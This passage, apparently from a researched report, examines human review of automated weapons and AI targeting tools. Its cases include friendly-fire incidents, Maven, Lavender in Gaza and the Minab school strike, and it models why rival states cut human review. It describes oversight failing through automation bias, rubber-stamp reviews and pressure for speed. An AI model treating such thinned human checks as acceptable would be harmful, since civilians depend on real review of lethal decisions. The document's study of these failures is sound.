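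Early on 22 December, local time, Gettysburg destroyed one F/A-18 and narrowly missed another, but nobody died. One pilot saw the missile rise as he descended towards the carrier, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Like the Tornado, the jet was flying home towards the forces that mistook it for a missile or an enemy.

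The Navy published its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes rapid mistakes that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. In a summary quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor group cohesion and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". In the Navy, forceful backup means speaking up firmly when you think a colleague or superior is making a mistake.

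According to a news report republished by Ubirata Online, the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and his team was unable to help him regain it. The report quotes the investigation's judgement that the decisions to shoot were wrong given all the information available to him. It also describes how a German warship mistakenly fired at an American drone in February 2024. The missiles missed because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

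### Does a supervisor make an automated weapon safe?

| Case | What the machine got wrong | What people got wrong | Time available | Independent source at hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Sensor data accurate; displays made the altitude trend hard to see | Reported a climb as a descent and a stray code as an F-14 | About 7 minutes from detection; under 1 minute at the end | Yes, a nearby US ship was tracking the airliner |
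| Tornado, 2003 | Classified a jet as a missile | Trusted the classification and fired early | About 1 minute | Only through a radio relay |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Reported a missile that did not exist | Readied launchers that were in automatic mode | Not published | Uncertain; links between units were weak |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Displayed wrong directions after a faulty set-up | Misjudged an airliner and fired without permission | Well under the few minutes of the flight | Yes, but the operator could not reach it |
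| Gettysburg, 2024 | Equipment failures contributed | Misidentified two returning jets | Minutes | Yes, the jets' own carrier was nearby |

These cases show that an automated weapon can be unsafe even with a human supervisor. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted on the system's mistake, and the tactical director's response to a false track in April 2003 led to a launch. On the Vincennes, the crew made the mistake themselves. In several cases, somebody nearby had information that could have corrected the error, but it did not reach the decision-maker in a form he would notice or believe.

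These cases do not prove that the weapons would be safer without supervisors. Patriot would probably have fired at the Tornado and the false missile track even with nobody at the console. The public record also omits most of the supervisors' successes, because a correct refusal to fire rarely leads to an inquiry. Nobody has published how many friendly aircraft Patriot crews spared in 2003, so we cannot tell how much protection the crews added.

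More human intervention can also make a system less safe. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the correct angle more reliably than they do. She argues that a "human-in-the-loop" creates a false sense of security. Her example supports automating a narrow task under known conditions, but Patriot had to identify unfamiliar objects in crowded airspace with incomplete data. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports a high level of automation during a large missile attack, when operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed.

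A supervisor's veto is also useless when the machine fails to detect a threat. In 1991, a timing error in Patriot's software made the system less precise the longer it ran, and a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Ding notes that specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

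Hawley and Ding disagree about whether such accidents are inevitable. Hawley calls the 2003 shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex systems will sooner or later produce through unexpected interactions. Ding replies that many of the causes were predictable and that designers could have removed them by listening to operators earlier. The exact sequence that killed the F/A-18 pilot would have been hard to foresee, but the poor IFF, the weak links and the crews' excessive trust were foreseeable. Exercises and Hawley's own paper had already pointed to some of them.

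After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved each shot. That made another mistaken launch much less likely. But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to request approval, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. The restriction was not tested against a missile, because Iraq fired no more for Patriot to intercept.

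## Why does competition for speed reduce human review?

An armed force that expects a fast and capable enemy has less freedom to add checks than the US Air Force had in Iraq in 2003. It may also struggle to keep the checks it already has, even if everyone wants a person in control. The reasons differ between conventional targeting, where commanders largely set their own pace, and nuclear warning, where the incoming missile's flight time limits how long leaders have to decide.

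### The fear of a faster rival

Military planners also describe each side's decision-making in a battle as a loop. According to ABC 17 News, those who complete it fastest have an advantage. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to guarantee human involvement in lethal decisions, accepts that the advantage is real. For example, a missile launcher that stays in one place for twenty minutes will escape a force that needs thirty to find and strike it.

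Human review takes some of those minutes, so a commander who expects the enemy to skip it has a reason to skip it too. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which it approved without announcement in April 2026 and Bloomberg revealed in June, follows this reasoning. According to the story as carried by NDTV, the doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

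A government that expects its enemy to cut human review has a reason to cut its own, even if it doesn't know what the enemy has done. If both governments expect this of each other, each can honestly describe its own cuts as a response to the other.

### A game with two states

A simple game shows how two states can end up with less review than either wants. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

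Suppose two states each choose whether to keep or cut human review. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one cuts it, that state is faster and gets 4, while the slower one gets 1. If both cut it, neither is faster and both face a more dangerous rival, so each gets 2. Reviewers also prevent accidents, so cutting review lowers a state's payoff by c, the expected loss from accidents.

| | B keeps review | B cuts review |
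|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 − c |
| **A cuts review** | A gets 4 − c, B gets 1 | A gets 2 − c, B gets 2 − c |

If B keeps review, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 − c by cutting it. If B cuts review, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 − c by cutting it. In both cases, A does better by cutting review only if c is below 1. If c is 0.5, both states cut review and get 1.5 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 1.5, each state does better by keeping review, whatever the other does.

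But governments act on the accident cost they expect, which may be wrong. Suppose c is really 1.5 and both governments think it is 0.5. Both will cut review, and each will end up with 0.5 instead of 3. Underestimating accidents is enough to start the race, even if neither government is aggressive. If only A makes the mistake, A falls only from 3 to 2.5, while B falls from 3 to 1 despite having judged the risk correctly.

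A government might also estimate accidents accurately but ignore the harm to other people. If foreign civilians bear 0.7 of a total harm of 1.5, a government that counts only its own losses will put the harm at 0.8 and cut review.

In this version of the game, a state that knows accidents are very harmful never copies a careless rival. That changes if being the only slow state is disastrous. Suppose the slower state gets 0 instead of 1, and c is still 1.5. If B keeps review, A gets 3 by keeping it and 2.5 by cutting it. If B cuts review, A gets 0 by keeping it and 0.5 by cutting it. A now does best by matching B, so it should cut review if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. Two states that distrusted each other would get 0.5 each instead of the 3 each they would get with trust, even if both judged the danger of accidents perfectly.

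Better accident data would therefore prevent the first race, but it might not prevent the second, because there each state also needs a way to know what the other is doing.

In the game, review always slows a state down. In practice, a reviewer who rejects a decoy saves a missile, and a force gains nothing by striking the wrong targets quickly. States can also cut some kinds of review and keep others, an option the game leaves out.

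### Shorter missile flights

Blair's launch schedule leaves the president about seven minutes to deliberate. If the incoming missiles arrived seven minutes sooner and everyone else worked at the same pace, the president would have no time to deliberate. A weapon that arrived in six minutes, an estimate quoted by Lowther and McGiffin, would land before the first briefing ended.

Planners who want to be able to launch on warning must therefore shorten the president's deliberation or speed up the steps around it. They could instead give up that option and rely on submarines, which can retaliate after an attack. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, former US officials who worked on nuclear arms control, discuss the possibility that future AI will make the oceans "transparent", so that an enemy could find the submarines. Leaders would then lose their best reason not to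 hurry, because waiting would be more dangerous.

### More data than staff can read

In conventional targeting, much of the pressure comes from the amount of data. When the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Maven uses machine learning to find objects in the video for analysts to examine. ARI, which is generally wary of military AI, considers this the clearest example of automation that improves accuracy and reduces analysts' mistakes. The software can draw analysts' attention to video that would otherwise go unwatched, but analysts who look mainly at what it flags are unlikely to notice what it has missed.

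The project grew into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which also helps commanders manage targets. In a Palantir video from March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called the system revolutionary. ABC 17 News reports that staff previously used eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Most of that work was probably drudgery, but each transfer may also have given someone a chance to notice a mistake.

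Faster preparation also makes review look slow. Suppose staff spend 50 minutes preparing a target and 10 minutes reviewing it, so review takes a sixth of the total. If software cuts preparation to 10 minutes, the same review takes half. A manager who wants to save more time will then consider shortening the review, even though it takes no longer than before.

### Why a good record makes checking look wasteful

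If reviewers spend five minutes on each of 10,000 outputs in peacetime and find only two errors, they spend more than 400 hours per error, and an auditor could reasonably ask whether the review is worth the time. If the error rate rose to 2% in a war and the reviewers caught every error, the same review would take about four hours per error.

Error rates could well rise in a war. ARI points out that machine-learning systems perform well on data like their training data but can fail unpredictably on other data. It gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform badly on images of Russia or Germany. A system's peacetime record therefore predicts its performance least reliably when the enemy, the terrain or the weather is new.

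Serious accidents are rare enough that a good record may mean little, even if conditions stay the same. A force has a 77% chance of going five years without an accident if the yearly risk is 1 in 20, and a 92% chance if it is 1 in 60. Five years without one are therefore weak evidence about which risk the force faces. But if an accident counts as a loss of 30 on the game's scale, c is 1.5 at the higher risk, where the force would keep review, and 0.5 at the lower risk, where it would cut it.

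A government that does not record the harm it causes knows even less about c. Overton (2026) makes this complaint about Britain's Ministry of Defence in *Autonomous military targeting*. Overton writes for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, which wants the ministry to record civilian casualties.

### The Pentagon's push in 2026

On 9 January 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment usually means how well an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend.

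In terms of the game, Hegseth was asserting that c is low enough to make speed worthwhile. He may be right about much of what the strategy covers, including chatbots for three million staff, since most of the chatbots' mistakes will be minor and reversible. But the strategy also covers AI agents that support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a mistake could kill people. The public memo contains no estimate of either risk that Hegseth compared.

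#### Budgets, careers and the cost of saying no

Hegseth also changed what officials get credit for. He ordered monthly reports on how fast seven leading projects deploy AI and a ranking of other AI efforts by "speed and impact". He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them. Future funding would depend mainly on how much people used a system and how much it helped their mission. Officials would review the budgets of exercises that did not make meaningful use of AI.

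A measure of mission impact could include mistakes avoided, but usage is easier to count. Judged by usage, a unit that often rejected a system's recommendations might look as if it had failed to adopt the system. Although the strategy does not mention promotions, project leaders who must show their progress to the deputy secretary every month have an obvious reason to show that they are moving quickly.

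The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that such barriers were "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

Hegseth applied the same principle to defences against drones in a memo signed on 28 September. An official who rejects a request to use such equipment must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. ExecutiveGov describes no similar duty to explain an approval. An official who acts on doubts about a request therefore faces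 more paperwork, and more attention from superiors, than one who approves it.

There is a good case for the counter-drone memo, because troops under drone attack may die while they wait for approval. The memo allows temporary approvals only when testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable. It covers which equipment units may have and doesn't change the rules for using it. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

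Systems are also harder to restrict once an organisation depends on them. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg decided to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Every American combatant command already used it. ARI argues that such programmes gain supporters and that doctrine then adapts to the equipment, so Congress would find it easier to require human oversight before a system enters service than afterwards.

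#### What the targeting doctrine commits the Pentagon to

The doctrine's passage on complete autonomy is a forecast in a new chapter on the future of targeting. The doctrine also cautions against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and elsewhere states that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". This can be true of current systems even if the forecast about future ones is right. But being in charge can mean examining each target or setting rules that a machine applies. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 was also in charge, but his order caused a launch he did not intend. The official's assurance would be more informative if the Pentagon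 published how long commanders spend on each decision and how often they say no.

According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), a senior officer in American special operations has publicly urged troops to take care that AI uses violence only where they intend it to.

#### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest peacetime rank in the US armed forces. He said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). The command would both buy and use drones and robots, so that troops and engineers could adapt them quickly. A team called Project Agincourt will spend a year preparing for it (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

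The Pentagon has asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal year 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which manages drone development. That is more than 240 times the $226 million the group received in 2026, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026).

Project Agincourt's leaders set their first deadlines in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

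- By 4 December, the team would send guidance to the armed forces and tell the services to create career fields for robotics.
- By 31 December, it would discuss the command's proposed legal powers with Congress.
- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon would send President Trump its choice of commander.
- By 1 October 2027, the command would begin to operate.

According to the memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already had if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing or human review. The new career fields could still improve oversight, because specialists who spend their careers with autonomous systems would have time to learn the systems' weaknesses, unlike the Patriot operators whom the Army kept reassigning.

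#### Nuclear systems are a lower priority

Most of this activity concerns conventional forces. In a June 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Some nuclear projects continue, such as using AI to protect the NC3 network from cyberattacks. The rush to adopt AI in targeting is therefore poor evidence that the United States is also automating nuclear decisions.

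### China, Russia and Britain

Outsiders know much less about America's rivals. Hegseth's January memo refers to "adversaries" but names neither China nor Russia, and its public part contains no evidence that either has cut human review. China agreed publicly with the United States in November 2024 that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. But Vaddi calls the way each country is bringing AI into its armed forces "a well-kept secret". In the second version of the game, such secrecy alone could start a race, because each state has to guess what the other is doing.

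Russia reportedly uses Lancet attack drones that can find targets by themselves, but it is unclear how involved people are in the final decision, according to in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of Financial Times reporting. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can recognise and attack preset types of military target.

Jamming is another reason for this autonomy, besides speed. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators. An operator who has lost contact with a drone cannot review its target, however much time there is. ARI considers lost contact the strongest military case for autonomy, but also thinks the risk of unintended attacks is highest then, because nobody can call the drone back.

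In the spring of 2026, Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that commanders must be able to take the person out of the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not accept the same limits. He said this did not contradict British policy, and pointed out that some British missiles already find and strike targets with limited human intervention.

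Carns may be right about the policy, because its wording is loose. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", and very little oversight could be appropriate when a missile is seconds away. His argument about adversaries is harder to assess because it depends on a prediction of how they will behave. Britain has since changed government, and *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says the new one has "doubled down" on its ambitions for military AI.

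### Does automation give people more time to think?

When software saves time, people may deliberate longer or act sooner, depending on who sets the deadline and how the organisation uses the time. Supporters of automation often argue that it should improve human judgement, because people who spend less time collecting information can spend more time thinking about it. In June, Stanley said that a new network of AI agents would give commanders "faster access to better information while keeping human judgment at the center".

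The argument that faster software gives people more time to decide is most plausible for nuclear warning, because faster software does not make the missiles arrive sooner. McGuire says that AI will greatly help early warning and belongs throughout the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, provided that the decision to use nuclear weapons stays with the president. If software let the president's first briefing end after seven minutes instead of ten, the president could deliberate for ten minutes instead of seven.

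But software cannot make the ground radars detect the missiles any sooner. In Blair's schedule, they do so 10 to 15 minutes after launch. A president who finished the briefing at minute 7 and used all the extra time would still decide at minute 17, after the radars had reported. A president who took only the usual seven minutes would decide at minute 14, possibly before the radars had confirmed anything. The time saved helps only if the procedure requires the president to wait for the radar report, or the president chooses to.

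In air defence, the enemy also sets the deadline, so how crews use any extra seconds depends largely on their training. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the Army had taught its crews to engage early. A faster computer might have given them longer to check the track, but with that training they might have fired sooner instead.

Conventional targeting often has no outside deadline, so commanders can use saved time to process more targets. For example, if software cuts preparation from 50 minutes per target to 10, an officer who both prepares and reviews targets can get through more of them in an eight-hour shift.

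| Targets per shift | Minutes to prepare each | Minutes left to review each |
|---|---|---|
| 8, without the software | 50 | 10 |
| 8, with the software | 10 | 50 |
| 24, with the software | 10 | 10 |
| 40, with the software | 10 | 2 |

The same software can give an officer five times as long to review each target, or a fifth as long, depending on how many targets the commander wants. The officer gains time only if the commander asks for fewer than 24 targets. A commander who fears a faster rival, or whose funding depends on usage, has reasons to ask for more. When a target has a deadline, such as a launcher about to move, the extra minutes could go to review without any loss of speed.

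American documents suggest that, in targeting, the Pentagon mainly wants faster action. The doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and "increase the tempo of operations". Hegseth's strategy requires regular measurements of cycle time but not of the time people spend on review. ARI reports that AI sped up target production in the 2026 war with Iran. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting might move faster than people can check it.

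Automation can also improve review. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped for more AI, including automatic checks of each proposed target against public sources such as Google Maps. The software would alert a person if the map showed something unexpected. Such a check might take seconds and catch a mistake that a tired analyst had missed. The person alerted would still need time to investigate, and the commander would have to be willing to delay a decision on the target.

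## How closely do people review targets that software suggests?

Armed forces that use targeting software have published little about how long their staff spend on each suggested target or how many they reject. Most of what outsiders know about these reviews in Gaza and Iran comes from anonymous soldiers and officials. Their accounts conflict on some points, but they help show where a person could have stopped a strike and what that person would have needed to know.

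### From data to strike

In a 2020 exercise in North Carolina, an AI program scanned satellite images and suggested a disused tank as a target. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Checking that the object is a tank may be enough in an exercise, but in a war somebody must also ask whether the target is lawful and who is near it.

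The corps then refined the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists the steps that soldiers practised. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what users see on the screen. The table combines the two accounts and adds the people who could intervene.

| Step | What the software does | Who could stop the strike |
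|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Combines images, signals and existing records | An analyst who corrects an outdated record |
| Find and identify | Draws a yellow box around a possible target | An analyst who rejects the label |
| Filter | Displays friendly forces and civilians in the area | Staff who find that the target is unlawful or too close to civilians |
| Choose a weapon | Ranks the available weapons by time, distance and fuel | An operator who sees that none is suitable |
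| Approve | Sends the request up the chain of command | A commander who refuses |
| Fire | Passes the order to the firing unit | Anyone with authority to cancel before launch |
| Assess damage | Displays and stores the results | Nobody for this target, though an analyst could prevent a similar mistake |

As in missile warning, a common-cause failure can defeat several of these checks at once. If a record wrongly lists a school as a barracks, an analyst, an operator and a commander can all approve a strike on the school because they trust the same record.

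Rejecting a wrong label is the easiest of these jobs to measure. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. The data are old, and it is unclear how many errors were missed objects and how many were false identifications. But Probasco describes a unit of soldiers that noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

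### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel has used two decision-support systems in Gaza, Lavender and Gospel, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. The best-known claims about human review concern Lavender. In *‘Lavender’*, an article for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, Abraham (2024) reported that the system had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination.

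Early in the war, according to the article, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the software had chosen a person or to look at the raw intelligence. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source said that officers often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. A source called B. said verification took "just a few seconds", according to Common Dreams.

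Abraham also reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. For instance, it might mark someone who had the same name as a Hamas member or had inherited a member's phone number. Before this war, Israel allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative, according to Fortune (2024).

These claims rest on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence, as The Conversation points out. The Guardian published a similar account, but it relied on the same six people, so it does not independently confirm their claims. Only one of them gave the figure of 20 seconds, which may be accurate for that person's unit but not for every unit or the whole war. None of this is evidence about how people reviewed Gospel's recommendations.

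The Israeli military says that the software's data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The military is denying that Lavender chose whom to bomb, but its statement does not show how carefully anyone reviewed the choice, since an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the decision.

Kahn and colleagues object more strongly, citing 2024 reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin to say that the early claim about reviewers having only seconds was likely incorrect. In their view, the way Israel used Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. They make this objection in a footnote and don't say how long reviews did take, so it casts doubt on the 20-second figure but doesn't refute it.

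The confidence threshold matters a great deal whichever account is right. Suppose software scores how likely each person is to be a militant. With a strict threshold, it lists 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. With a looser one, it lists 5,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. A commander who loosens the threshold gives the same reviewers 20 times as many mistakes to find and a fifth as much time to check each name.

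Commanders also decide how many civilian deaths they will accept in a strike. Abraham described the army's policy on this as permissive, and his sources said that Israel bombed many suspects in their own homes. Even if a reviewer spent an hour correctly establishing that a man was a militant, the strike could still kill his family. The limit commanders set could affect these deaths more than the software's accuracy or the length of the review.

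Israeli personnel were warier of software in the experiment described earlier, but there they could follow their own judgement. Officers who have been told to adopt a list may approve names they would otherwise question.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The earlier cell handled targets that US forces had to strike quickly, and many people consider it the most efficient in American history.

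The newer cell did this in exercises, against practice targets. Probasco interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise, but left out operational details because the system was in use. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the software saves labour, but not that 20 people would approve as few wrong targets in a war as 2,000 did.

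Much of the saved labour was probably data gathering rather than review. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that staff used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that rough estimate applied to a cell of 2,000, the cell would have done as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 whose software did all the gathering could do only a third as much in total, even though each person would have far more time to think.

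CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. Its evidence covers speed and staffing, which can't show whether rigour and judgement are preserved. Manual work also causes mistakes, as Probasco notes, so having fewer people copy data between systems could reduce errors. The risk is in asking the smaller team to do more. Army leaders hoped that Maven would help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. If 20 people split that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

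### The war with Iran

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven existed. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven had performed.

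The role of the language models inside Maven is also unclear. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces struck about that many. If both figures are right, either people rejected very few suggestions or many of the targets came from elsewhere. In June, Amnesty International USA complained that the public had no further information about whether AI played a part in the strike that caused the most concern.

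#### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By about 2017, walls separated it from the base. Satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database, which continued to list it as military.

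Bloomberg described the Pentagon's internal inquiry after speaking to more than two dozen current and former officials, as The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays. The officials blamed a series of preventable lapses:

- The order for an overwhelming opening assault left staff less time to finalise targets.
- Maven helped them do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars.
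- After staff cuts, nobody from the teams that assess the risk to civilians reviewed the site.
- Some personnel at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to notice old or contradictory intelligence.

Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* report the same findings, but they also rely on Bloomberg, so they are not independent confirmation.

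The Pentagon has been slow to publish its own account. In March an unnamed official said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (OPB, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). Central Command received the investigators' findings in April, Egypt Independent reports. In May the head of Central Command said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In mid-October, advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way.

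#### Software, old data or human review?

The leaked findings do not attribute the strike to a malfunction, and there is no evidence that Maven failed to work as designed or chose the school by itself. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing indicates its software was at fault. But after the strike, the company added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these tools had already found some anomalies. This suggests that an automatic check was feasible, but not that Palantir had earlier agreed to provide one.

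Early reports blamed people instead of AI. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the strike probably resulted from a common human error, and sources gave the same explanation in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. These reports are compatible with the later finding of over-reliance on AI, because expecting software to make a check that it does not make is also a human error. Staff who assumed the record was sound because no alert appeared made an error of omission, which is a type of automation bias error.

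Three of CNN's sources gave a different account, saying that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly prompted staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different system from Maven, or if different people made the two mistakes. But the remedies differ, because more alerts would help staff who wrongly assumed that the software was checking the data, but not staff who ignored the alerts they already had.

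The age of the images is also uncertain. The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch, so the images were probably older, or somebody looked at them and did not recognise a school.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. Neither conclusion depends on whether software or a person introduced the error, because the armed force has the duty to check the target. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report, as having "accomplished nothing for human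 rights".

### How many minutes does each target get?

Nobody has published how many people reviewed targets for the war with Iran. As an illustration, 20 reviewers who each spent a full eight-hour shift reviewing targets would have a total of 9,600 minutes a day.

| Targets a day | Minutes each, with one reviewer per target | Minutes each, with two reviewers per target |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 32 | 16 |
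| 500 | 19.2 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The team would need 100 reviewers to give each of 5,000 targets the 9.6 minutes it can give each of 1,000. Reviewers would also have less time than average for each target during busy periods. About seven of the 20 reviewers would be on duty at a time if the team covered all 24 hours. If 500 targets arrived within two hours, those seven would have about 1.7 minutes for each.

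The real workload could have been higher or lower. The strike figures leave out targets that people reviewed and rejected, which also take time. But staff prepared target lists before the war, so they did not have to review all the first day's 1,000 targets on that day. The calculation fits the later pace of 300 to 500 a day better, if most of those targets were new.

Officers allegedly spent 20 seconds reviewing each name suggested by Lavender. At that rate, one officer could review 30,000 names in about 21 eight-hour shifts. Twenty officers spending ten minutes on each name could review the same list in about a month. A shortage of reviewers alone would therefore not explain 20-second reviews. If the allegation is true, commanders either needed the names very quickly or did not think a longer check was worth the extra staff.

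#### Why time alone does not measure a review

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds of human decision time before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Officers allegedly spent 20 seconds reviewing each of Lavender's targets, but the more serious problem is that they allegedly checked only that the target was male. If 100 of 1,000 listed people are there by mistake, and ten of those 100 are women, an officer who makes only this check will remove the ten women and approve the other 90, however long the check takes.

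A longer review also achieves little if the reviewer has only the record that caused the mistake. At Minab, ten more minutes with the old database entry might have changed nothing, but a quick look at a recent satellite image might have revealed the school. Amnesty International USA points out that, soon after the strike, it and several news organisations established that the building had been a school for years.

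Harder targets should get more time than simple ones. A team that averages 9.6 minutes per target could spend five minutes on each of 900 simple targets and 51 minutes on each of the 100 hardest. That would probably be a better use of its time than giving a tank in open desert as much attention as a building in a town. A final check can also be short if someone else has already examined the evidence thoroughly.

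Twenty seconds is too short for a reviewer to read the raw intelligence on a person, check for mistaken identity and find out who else lives in the house. A very short review is therefore good evidence of poor oversight if no careful check came before it, but a long review is not good evidence that the oversight worked. Judging that requires knowing how many of the wrong targets the reviewers stopped, and neither Israel nor the United States has published such a figure for these wars.

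## How do institutions treat people who doubt the machine?

Reviewers get little credit for stopping a wrong strike, because nobody sees the deaths they prevented, but they may have to explain why an enemy escaped if they stop a correct one. Their willingness to override a machine therefore depends partly on what they expect to happen to them afterwards.

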